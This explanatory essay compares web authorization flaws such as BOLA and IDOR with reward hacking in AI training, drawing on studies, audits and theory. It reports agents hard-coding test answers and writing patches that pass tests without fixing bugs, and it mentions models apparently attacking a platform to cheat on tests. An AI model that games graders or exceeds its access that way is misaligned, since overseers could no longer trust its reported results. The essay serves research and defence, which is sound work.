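# How agents find and exploit gaps between a system's rules and its designers' intent: authorization flaws and reward hacking compared

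## What a gap between rule and intent is

In both authorization flaws and reward hacking, a computer system accepts something its designers did not want it to accept. An authorization flaw is a mistake in the part of a program that decides who may do what. It may, for example, let one customer of an online shop read another customer's orders. In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score without doing the work that the score's designers wanted to measure. Security engineers have mostly studied authorization flaws, and machine-learning researchers have mostly studied reward hacking, but people have noticed the similarity before. In *The Big Idea*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and he includes loopholes in the tax code. Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) applies the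 idea to AI systems that reach a goal in a way their designers never intended.

### Two examples

On an invoicing website, each invoice belongs to one customer's account. When a request for an invoice arrives, the code checks that the sender has logged in, looks up the invoice by its number and returns it, without checking whose invoice it is. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding such flaws, prints the few lines of code in which this goes wrong. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (Kaur, 2026) describes what a user would see. A user whose own invoice is number 1041 changes the number in the address to 1042, and a colleague's invoice loads. The user has not stolen a password, and the code has run exactly as written.

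In the other example, an AI model must write a function that takes a year and returns the date of Easter Sunday. Three tests check the results for 2024 (31 March), 2025 (20 April) and 2026 (5 April). The model can work out the calendar rule, which is fiddly, or write a table with three rows. Both versions pass the tests, but the table version has no date to return for 2027.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treats passing tests as a stand-in for working code and reports that current agents hard-code answers to the tests that check their work. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly notes that a scoring program that runs only the visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

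### The gap as a set

A system's enforced rule is what it actually checks, whether that is an access check in code or the computation of a score. The set *A* contains everything the enforced rule accepts, and the set *I* contains everything the designers intend to accept, whether or not anyone wrote that intention down. The gap is *A* minus *I*, which is everything the rule accepts that the designers did not intend to accept.

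On the invoicing site, the members of these sets are requests. Suppose the site has two customers, Ana, who owns invoice 1041, and Ben, who owns 1042. Ana, Ben and a visitor who has not logged in can each request either invoice, so there are six possible requests. The enforced rule rejects the visitor's two requests and accepts the other four, which make up *A*. The designers intend to allow only Ana's request for 1041 and Ben's request for 1042. The gap therefore contains the other two accepted requests, Ana's for 1042 and Ben's for 1041.

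Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, use the same construction for access control in general. They write *P* for the intended policy and *P*-impl for the decision the code makes; each assigns "allow" or "deny" to every possible request. An application is vulnerable if *P*-impl allows at least one request that *P* denies. They also define the reverse set, *I* minus *A*, which holds the legitimate requests that the code wrongly refuses. A repair that refused every request would close the gap but make the site useless, so Liu and colleagues want a repair to block every request that exploits the reported flaw and to leave legitimate requests working.

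In the coding task, *A* contains every program that returns the right date for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and *I* contains every program that returns the right date for every year. The three-row table is in the gap. A fourth test would exclude it, but a table with four rows would still pass.

A grader can also reject correct work. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models programming problems in which one test expects a wrong output. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass every test only by producing the wrong output.

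The Easter gap also contains honest mistakes. A program might mishandle a rare exception in the calendar rule and give the wrong Sunday for 1981, yet pass all three tests. That is a false acceptance, a single case in which the enforced rule accepts what the intent rejects, but few people would call it hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) likewise separates unearned passes that show an agent exploiting the scoring from those that show only that the check was too weak.

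Whether there is a gap can depend on what the sets contain. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that completed a data-matching task with the same reward. In one run, the agent worked out the answer from the data supplied. In the other, it copied the answer from files it had found online. If the members of *A* and *I* are finished answers, both runs look fine. If the members are trajectories, meaning the records of an agent's steps during a task, the copying run falls into the gap. The two runs also show that a loophole can exist without an agent using it, since the agent that worked out the answer had access to the same loophole.

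Using sets also assumes that membership is a yes-or-no question. When a reward is a number, *A* therefore needs a cut-off score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues avoid a cut-off in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by asking whether raising the measured reward can ever lower the true one.

A harder problem is that *I* appears nowhere in the enforced rule, so the same code can have a gap under one intent and none under another. Duarte and colleagues point out that the invoicing code would be correct, unchanged, in an application where invoices are shared documents. Similarly, the three-row Easter table is a sensible answer for a client who wants a calendar covering only 2024 to 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, developers rarely document the access policy they have in mind, and the source code is often its only real specification. An investigator therefore often cannot check the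 code against a separate record of the intent. Sometimes the intent is itself vague. A table of every Easter from 1900 to 2100 might well satisfy the person who set the task, but that person may never have thought about it.

### Terms from security

A US government *Glossary* describes authentication as establishing confidence in the validity of a person's identity. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authorization as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects such as data or applications. The invoicing site authenticates Ana properly but doesn't check whether she is authorized to access invoice 1042. Duarte and colleagues write the authorization decision as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which holds when user *u* may act on resource *r*.

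Broken object-level authorization, or BOLA, is a failure to check whether a user may act on the specific record they request. It comes in several kinds, and the invoice site is the simplest example. Kaur treats BOLA as the root cause and swapping an identifier, 1042 for 1041, as one technique for exploiting it.

Sources disagree on whether BOLA is a business-logic flaw, a weakness in which valid operations of an application violate a policy specific to that application. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that automated tools can struggle to find these flaws because they typically involve legitimate use of the application's functions. The invoice site fits this description, since its page is meant for requesting invoices by number. But OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security,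 distinguishes such flaws from broken or missing controls, and the invoice site lacks a control. Liu and colleagues still class broken access control as a logic vulnerability, because only the application's own rules determine which accesses are violations. That dependence on the application's own rules matters more for a comparison with reward hacking than how BOLA is classified.

### Terms from AI

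An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes an action such as running a command or opening a page, observes the result, and then picks its next action. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, scoring its behaviour with a number called the reward and making rewarded behaviour more likely.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The designers want a clean house with everything in its place, but they leave that goal implicit. If the explicit objective is to minimise visible clutter, the robot can meet it by hiding things under the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general principle that training optimises the reward someone implemented, regardless of what the designer imagined.

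Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases in which an agent games a flawed reward from cases in which it breaks a constraint that developers thought the environment imposed. The second kind is close to an authorization flaw, because the developers believed they had forbidden something that the environment allowed.

A grader is whatever decides the score. It may be a set of tests (such as the three Easter tests), a verifier program that checks an answer by fixed rules, or another model acting as judge.

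An oracle is an independent check of whether a violation of intent took place. A grader that agreed with a perfect oracle in every case would leave no gap. For the Easter function, someone could run the submitted program on fifty other years. For the invoice site, a tester could log in as Ana, request invoice 1042 and see whether Ben's invoice comes back, though this works only because the tester already knows that 1042 is Ben's. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a hacking response by comparing the grader with an oracle. Such a response earns the reward while the loophole is open and fails once the researchers remove it.

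### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

If the model writes its three-row table during training, the grader returns full reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write such tables. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls this misspecified-reward exploitation. Suppose that after training, a customer gives the model the same task, with the three tests visible, and the model writes the table again. It receives no reward this time, and nothing in the model changes. The essay calls this task gaming, which means taking shortcuts or cheating on a task set out in the prompt.

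People use "reward hacking" for cheating whether or not the model is rewarded for it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that tests advanced AI models, applies the term to cheating on evaluations, though a footnote acknowledges that the models receive no reward for their evaluation scores. METR attributes the cheating to a habit the models learned in training.

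Task gaming may come from a flawed training reward, but it isn't proof of one. According to the essay, training a model on documents about reward hacking can also produce task gaming, with no flawed reward involved. A flawed reward can also have effects other than task gaming. For example, a reward based on human preferences can teach a model to flatter its users, which need not involve cheating on any task.

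When NIST judges whether an evaluation is valid, it considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This is because an unintended solution makes the measurement invalid even if the model broke no explicit instruction.

From here on, "reward hacking" means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what its designers wanted it to measure, whether or not the score feeds back into the model. This is the wide sense of the term, equivalent to "specification gaming". "Reward hacking during training" refers to the narrow sense. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note both usages and write "deployment-time specification gaming" for what finished models do. The wide sense fits the set definition because that definition does not depend on what happens to a score afterwards.

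### Whether methods carry over

Authorization and reward both have a gap of the form *A* minus *I*. Does a method that finds this gap in one domain also find it in the other? The question is somewhat urgent because, as Rogero recounts, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

Zheng and colleagues liken an opening for reward hacking to a software vulnerability. They search evaluation tasks with taint analysis, a security technique that traces how untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation. The approach is promising, but Duarte and colleagues argue that taint analysis has limits even within security. It catches attacks in which a user's input corrupts a database command, because that defect looks similar in every application, but it does not by itself specify whether Ana may read invoice 1042.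 Zheng and colleagues meet a similar limit in the run that copied its answers. That run crossed no structural boundary, so identifying it as a shortcut required a judgement about what the downloaded files were.

How far a method carries over depends on who or what is searching, what feedback the search gets, and where knowledge of the intent comes from. On the invoice site, a tester or an attacker deliberately looks for a gap. In reinforcement learning, the training process searches, and it can find a gap that nobody was looking for. Ana's request returns an invoice or an error, while the Easter program returns a score. Both results show what the rule accepts, but not what the designer intended. A reward also pushes the next attempt towards whatever scored well, which an error page does not do on its own.

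Duarte and colleagues name two existing sources of intent for web applications: testers who send requests from different accounts and compare the responses, and engineers who read the code route by route. For the Easter function, the intent might come from tests the model never saw, or from a reader who opens the file and sees that it contains three rows and no arithmetic.

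## How access checks come to permit the wrong action

Suppose Ana logs in to an invoicing site and requests invoice 1042, which belongs to Ben. Her browser sends the invoice number along with a session token, a string that the site issued when she logged in. The server looks up the token and confirms that the request comes from Ana. It then confirms that customers may use the invoice page, retrieves invoice 1042 from the database, and sends it to Ana without checking whether the invoice belongs to her.

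MITRE's *CWE-639*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, includes an invoice lookup with the same omission. The page lists only the customer's own invoices, and the code guards against injection, an attack that slips database commands into the text a user submits. But the list only controls what customers see, and the server accepts any invoice number, including those not on the customer's list. In the terms of the first section, the list shows roughly what the designers intend to accept (*I*), while the server accepts a larger set (*A*).

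Developers leave out the ownership check for several reasons, according to *Why Broken Access Control Still Dominates the OWASP Top 10 in 2026?*, a post by Auth0, which sells login and authorization software. Some treat a valid session token as proof of permission, though it only identifies the user. Others, working under deadline, miss that the server must check permission for every record in every request. In large systems, different teams write the checks for different services, and the checks aren't always consistent.

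A check can also run correctly on outdated permissions. Auth0 gives the example of an employee who moves from sales to finance to operations and keeps the access from all three jobs because nobody removed the old permissions.

A small change fixes the invoice page. The code can search for number 1042 among only Ana's invoices instead of all invoices, so the search finds nothing. Both Auth0 and Kaur recommend this pattern.

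### Why the response looks normal

When Ana opens Ben's invoice, the server returns the same success code and page layout as when Ben opens it himself. The server's log would show a logged-in customer viewing an invoice. Auth0 points out that tools for testing a running website often count such a reply as a success, because they have no information about whose data it should contain. A tester who controls two accounts knows which data belongs to each and can spot the error.

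Unauthorized changes can attract even less attention. Many companies monitor for bulk transfers of data out of their systems, and Kaur notes that this monitoring is unlikely to detect a deletion.

Some sites try to reduce the risk by replacing invoice numbers with long random strings. This makes Ben's invoice harder for Ana to find, but it doesn't change which requests the server accepts. If the string leaks through another page, her request still works. Kaur could determine the type of identifier in 51 reported flaws, and in 20 of them it was something other than a running number, such as a username, an email address or an encoded string. Some of the encoded strings decoded to running numbers.

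### BOLA, IDOR and the OWASP lists

Security engineers often call what Ana did an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP introduced that term in 2007 and BOLA in 2019. Kaur uses IDOR for swapping identifiers and BOLA for the missing check that allows it. Used this way, BOLA also covers cases in which the user could not have guessed the identifier and had to get it from somewhere else.

Usage varies, though. Auth0 treats BOLA as the newer name for IDOR. MITRE suspects that IDOR is part of BOLA but says the relationship needs more research. MITRE also notes that OWASP's idea of IDOR includes path traversal, in which a user gets a server to open files outside the folder it should serve.

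BOLA also differs from broken function-level authorization, in which users can reach a function that should be closed to them altogether. This would be the case if Ana could open a staff-only page for issuing refunds. In the BOLA example, she is allowed to use the invoice page, but the server wrongly gives her access to a particular invoice.

BOLA came first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions of OWASP's ranking of security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a server. The 2023 edition is the most recent, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. OWASP also ranks risks for web applications in general, and gives 2025 as the latest version of that list. Broken access control took first place there in 2021 and kept it in the near-final draft of the 2025 version, according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added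 to OWASP Top 10*.

BOLA is only part of the category that ranks first. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists forty weaknesses under broken access control, including the one in the invoice example. The ranking also measures how many applications have a weakness, not how often it occurs in each one. SecurityWeek explains that OWASP asked for the number of applications tested and the number with at least one instance of each weakness. A site with a hundred unprotected pages therefore counts the same as a site with one. OWASP combined these figures with scores for how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage it does. OWASP chose two of the ten categories by polling practitioners, because automated testing misses some problems.

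### What reported cases look like

The rankings give little idea of what BOLA looks like in practice, so Kaur examined 200 published reports from HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outside researchers to report security flaws and sometimes publish the reports after fixing them. The reports dated from January 2021 to January 2026 and carried the label "IDOR" or "Improper Access Control". A first filter removed 78, including about 35 that described an entirely different kind of vulnerability. Kaur fully classified 107 reports and confirmed 84 of them as BOLA, or 42% of the original 200. Counting labels on HackerOne therefore overestimates how common BOLA is.

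Kaur sorted the 84 confirmed cases into six families:

| Family | What the server fails to check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | Whether the user may change, delete or trigger something that belongs to someone else | 35 | 41.7% |
| Direct object reference | Whether the user may read a record whose identifier they know or can easily guess | 31 | 36.9% |
| Tenant isolation | Whether the record belongs to the user's own organisation | 7 | 8.3% |
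| Workflow-context | Whether permission still holds after the record's status changes, for example after someone archives it | 5 | 6.0% |
| Chained disclosure | Whether the user may open a record whose identifier leaked from another part of the system | 4 | 4.8% |
| Object rebinding | Whether the owner named in the request is the real one | 2 | 2.4% |

In one action-level case, a logged-in user could delete another person's Mozilla account. One tenant-isolation case involved HackerOne itself, where a researcher found a way to read any organisation's private bug reports. Across all six families, 39 reports (46.4%) involved changing, deleting or triggering something, four more than the action-level family contains. Reading was the main unauthorized action in 44 reports. In 10 reports, the record belonged to someone with more privileges than the user, such as an administrator.

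Kaur argues that testers who check only whether one user can read another's data will miss a large share of real cases. The figures support that advice, but they don't establish that action-level flaws are the most common kind. HackerOne's own site supplied 13 of the 84 reports, and many of those 13 were about unauthorized actions. When Kaur gave each of the 29 organisations equal weight, the action-level share fell to 32.4%, below direct object reference at 37.5%.

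The labels are another source of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, filled in a fixed form for each report, and Kaur, the study's only author, reviewed the doubtful ones. To test the model's reliability, Kaur classified 20 reports without seeing its answers and agreed with it on 17. All three disagreements were about whether a report belonged to the action-level or the direct object reference family, the two candidates for most common family. In a quarter of the 84 cases, the report implied that one user had reached another's record but did not demonstrate it.

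The sample also favours flaws that HackerOne's readers found interesting, because Kaur sorted the reports by upvotes and took the top 200. A dull flaw found on thousands of sites could easily be missing. The sample could include only organisations that run HackerOne programmes and publish their reports, and only one case came from financial technology. The study is good evidence that these six kinds of failure occur, including at organisations with experienced security teams, but weak evidence of how common each one is across the web.

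### Flaws in business logic

A server can also accept the wrong action when the user works with only their own records. Suppose the invoicing site requires a manager to review every payment above $2,000. A user enters the payment on one page, the manager approves it on another, and a third page sends the money. If the third page doesn't check for an approval, a user who goes straight to it can pay without one. OWASP lists unreviewed transactions above $2,000 among its examples of business-logic problems. MITRE's *CWE-841* describes the general weakness as a failure to ensure that users carry out steps in the required order.

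Or suppose the site sells a premium plan and stores each customer's plan and address in an account record, which customers may edit when they move. If the server saves every field a customer sends, Ana can change her plan to premium without paying. Auth0 calls this type of attack mass assignment and describes it on fields that hold a user's role or company. An ownership check would not stop Ana because she owns the record, even though the designers wanted her to control only some of its fields.

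Unlike injection flaws, these business-logic flaws have no pattern in the code or traffic that marks them as flaws in every application. On a site where approval is optional, for example, going straight to payment might be a convenience. MITRE explains that people need to know the business rules to tell such a flaw from legitimate behaviour, and that the operations involved produce no clear errors in the code. OWASP suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if you can't understand a problem without understanding the business, it may well be a business-logic problem. Exploiting one can be easy because the application supports every action involved.

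Sources differ on how well automated tools can find these flaws. Auth0, which sells an alternative to scanners, argues that scanners cannot work out business rules from code. MITRE rates static analysis, which examines code without running it, as highly effective against the weakness in the invoice example, but in the same entry claims only that it finds some instances. Both positions can hold, because a tool can recognise a database lookup with no ownership check but can't determine from its form alone whether the application needs one. Kaur estimates that tools that test running sites would find between a fifth and a quarter of the flaws in the HackerOne sample by stepping through identifiers one number at a time.

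OWASP complains that people call anything a scanner can't find a business-logic flaw. Although these flaws have no signature, MITRE notes that many come down to familiar mistakes, such as a missing access check, faulty arithmetic or steps in the wrong order. It also reports a debate over whether they are a new kind of problem. Even when the type of mistake is familiar, recognising a particular instance requires knowing what the application is for.

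### Is BOLA only a bug?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that BOLA has little in common with reward hacking. On this view, BOLA is an ordinary bug. Everybody knows that Ben's invoices are private, and the developer only has to add the check they forgot. The designer of a reward, by contrast, has never written down the real goal and may be unable to.

Some published examples support the objection. In the code that accompanies MITRE's entry on skipped steps, a file server checks login and ownership before sending a file but checks neither before listing the files in a folder. The programmer evidently knew the rule, since the code applies it a few lines earlier. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes applications in which the server sends every record to the user's browser, and code in the browser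 decides which ones the user may edit or delete. Here, too, a developer wrote the rule, but put it where the user can bypass it.

Many authorization flaws arguably begin in the design, before anyone writes the code. Kaur cites a 2024 report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which found that exploits of broken object level authorization (BOLA) often result from design issues, and connects this finding with the workflow-context and object rebinding families. An application might check permission when it first grants access and never again. Suppose Ana lets an accountant see her invoices, and the accountant later moves to another firm. If nobody considered whether the access should continue, someone has to decide on a rule before a developer can write a check for it. More of these questions arise as software grows. Auth0 describes a document system that begins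 with a simple test of ownership and later adds teams, shared folders and administrator overrides, each with its own exceptions.

A well-known rule can also be wrong for a particular application. Wu and colleagues describe how BolaRay, an earlier tool for finding BOLA, sorts an application's data into four common patterns of access. Under one pattern, only an article's owner may update it. But in their example application, any user may "like" an article, and a like updates the article's record. BolaRay therefore applies a sensible rule to an action that the designers want to allow. Wu and colleagues had reason to pick an unflattering case because they were presenting a competing tool, but the case still shows that "owners only" is a guess about the designers' intent and is sometimes wrong.

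The reply refutes the claim that everyone always knows the missing rule, but it doesn't show that unstated policies usually cause BOLA. The two families that Kaur connects with design account for only 7 of the 84 reports, and many of the others resemble the case of Ana and Ben, where hardly anyone would dispute the rule. But the reports are a poor sample for measuring how often unstated policies cause BOLA. Each became public only after the organisation's own security team had confirmed the flaw, so cases where people disagreed about the designers' intent were less likely to appear.

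Reward designers also write down more of their intent than the objection implies. In the Easter example, the task description stated the intent, but the three tests didn't enforce it. Developers of both kinds of system can know what they want and still check for something weaker.

The two cases still differ in how hard the intent is to enforce once someone has stated it. The invoicing server stores the owner of every invoice and records who has logged in, so a single comparison gives the right answer for every customer and every invoice. A handful of Easter tests can't ensure the right date for every year, because a program can always pass them with a longer table. Some access policies are also hard to enforce. A hospital may want nurses to open a patient's record only while they are treating that patient, but its server may have no reliable information about who is treating whom. The server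 then has to check something it does store, such as which ward the nurse works on, and a nurse who looks up a neighbour on that ward out of curiosity will pass the check.

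## How graders come to reward the wrong behaviour

The hospital's server checks which ward a nurse works on because it can't check whom she is treating. The graders used in AI training make similar substitutions. Most of these graders are ordinary software. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. A typical grader marks a maths problem by finding the final answer in the model's response, converting it to a standard form and comparing it with an answer key. It marks code by running it against tests. Other graders use a second language model to judge the response.

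Any of these steps can go wrong. One maths grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so it would accept 20,001 when the answer was 20,000. Researchers got AI judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon. The answer key may contain mistakes, and in some setups the model can alter the grader itself.

These false acceptances have the same form as the invoicing site's missing ownership check. Both programs leave out a comparison and so accept something their designers wanted to keep out.

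Gupta and Joshi find that programs comparing answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct work, such as an answer of "0.5" when the key lists "1/2". Tests and AI judges more often accept wrong answers, with exceptions in both groups.

The problem is older than language models. In automated program repair, a program searches for a change to faulty code, called a patch, that makes the tests pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems whose patches passed the tests but broke the software. When one system repaired the interpreter for the PHP language, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. A later study of two repair systems found orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct ones.

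### When a higher score can mean worse work

Skalse and colleagues call the reward that training uses the proxy reward, and the reward the designers actually care about the true reward. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Each policy π has an expected proxy reward, *J*-proxy(π), and an expected true reward, *J*-true(π). The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

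*J*-proxy(π′) > *J*-proxy(π) and *J*-true(π′) < *J*-true(π).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would improve the score and make the work worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three, so the true reward is one point per clean room. One proxy reward gives a point only for a clean attic. Another gives one point each for a clean attic and a clean bedroom.

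| Policy | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and flip a coin to decide whether to clean the attic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because if the robot cleans only the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, its score rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The attic-and-bedroom proxy gives those two policies equal scores, and it is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If the robot can decide by coin flip, this proxy can be hacked too. Switching from one such policy to cleaning only the attic raises the score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.

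Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, such a set includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. The set of all policies meets this condition, as do the set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones. On any such set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

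Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two non-trivial sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. An open set of policies leaves room for that change, but a finite set may not. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. But language models choose words with finely adjustable probabilities, so they seem closer to the open-set case.

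A proxy can be hackable in the theorem's sense without leading to hacking, because the definition counts a bad pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive, since almost no imperfect proxy qualifies as unhackable. They also point out that a reward can be so unrelated to the goal that it was never a proxy, and that pursuing it arguably shouldn't count as reward hacking. Experiments are needed to find out how often real graders reward bad work.

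### How often coding tests accept a wrong fix

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of tasks built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch, which counts as a fix if it passes the tests. R2E-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training agents, each with a reference fix taken from the project's history.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many of these tasks accept a bad patch. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, the bug report, the relevant tests and the opening lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. A patch counted as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. One exploit returned the exact text that a test expected.

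On SWE-bench Verified, at least one of the model's patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, which the June version reported as a rate of 28.6%. Rajan later compared each passing patch with the reference fix, first line by line and then by running both on a handful of inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch matched the reference fix, apart from a trivial difference in one case. Excluding those three leaves 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%.

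The error is easy to make, because a model that is trying to cheat can end up doing the task. Rajan hid the reference fix from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched the reference. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes may be the right one. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Given the same information as Sonnet 4, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for an average of 57.8% of the tasks. The rate also depends on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks come from two software projects. On R2E-Gym, an exploit passed on between 2 and 4 of the 16 usable tasks. Rajan gives a range because the audit had kept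 only excerpts of the R2E-Gym patches, so nobody could run them again.

An attacker shows what the tests allow, which may be far from what agents normally submit. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train a coding agent. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. AI reviewers judged 6.4% to 10.5% of the 873 to be wrong, depending on the review, but no person checked those judgments.

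Other audits report higher rates. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classed 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches in SWE-Gym, a training collection, as wrong, each because an input exposed the error. Rajan reports that *TestJack* (2026), an audit that writes new tests for each passing submission, rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passes across five benchmarks. It rejected 43.5% on one of them, DeepSWE, where Rajan's stricter procedure confirmed errors in only 0.9% of the passes it checked. These two audits used different models and submissions, but a difference this large suggests that the measured error rate depends heavily on the rule for calling a patch wrong.

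Adding tests to close the gap is difficult. Of the AI-written tests that Rajan could evaluate, 61.9% failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected correct work, much like an access check on the invoicing site that refuses legitimate requests. Careful human repair also leaves gaps. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks, and Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

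### Whether models learn every false acceptance

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training produces more wrong code when the grader rewards it. The experiment's main criteria were fixed before any results were available. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 short Python problems. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

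After 400 training steps, Zhang tested both copies on new problems. The copy trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. During training, though, the weak tests had given 8.37 points more reward, which made the model look better than it was.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger test set and found that about 48% were wrong. Others failed because of faulty extra tests, time limits or similar problems, so the larger set was sometimes too strict. But the model still collected reward for a substantial amount of wrong code.

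But the model didn't produce more of that code as training went on. Answers that failed the larger test set made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On most of the problems Zhang examined closely, untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

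The training method helps explain this. It compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct answer and a wrong answer that both pass get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. The method reinforces only wrong code when every passing answer in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups that had a passing answer.

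The experiment shows that a model doesn't necessarily learn to exploit every wrong answer its grader accepts, but it doesn't show that weak tests are safe, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found no growth in exploitation in runs twice as long, although for one of those models the test could easily have missed a modest rise.

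Some evidence comes from larger models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a coding agent with 9 billion parameters and added tests that caught a quarter of the known wrong patches. The agent's scores on new tasks did not detectably change, but the other three quarters could still earn reward. The researchers saw a clearer effect when they repaired or replaced tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Scores then rose by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on another.

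A grader that accepts wrong answers can ruin training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a grader for arithmetic problems so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model improved but levelled off below the accuracy it reached with a correct grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, and the model learned to write something resembling a program and then make up its output.

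The results may differ because the planted word worked on every problem, while the errors in Zhang's experiment were scattered. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong answers were different programs, so there was no single trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. It is therefore important to predict which loopholes a model will find during training, and a grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to this.

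### When accepted errors grow

Random grading errors do less harm than systematic ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a grader that makes mistakes by chance and finds that wrong answers die out as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The Easter grader's error is systematic, because it accepts the three-row table every time.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a fixed grader of this kind. They assume that the grader never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the exact direction that raises the average reward fastest. They call any wrong answer that the grader accepts a hack, whether or not anyone intended to cheat. Let *p* be the probability that the grader accepts the model's answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer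 is then *p*(1 − *q*).

Training raises *p*, but it can also raise *q*. If *p* rises from 50% to 60% and *q* rises from 20% to 40%, the reward increases, but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 36%.

To find out when *q* rises, Moya and colleagues divide the possible answers into correct ones (*G*), hacks (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group there is a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. Call these directions *s*-G, *s*-H and *s*-N. The share of hacks grows exactly when

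(*s*-H − *s*-G) · (*s*-G − *s*-N) + *q*‖*s*-H − *s*-G‖² > 0.

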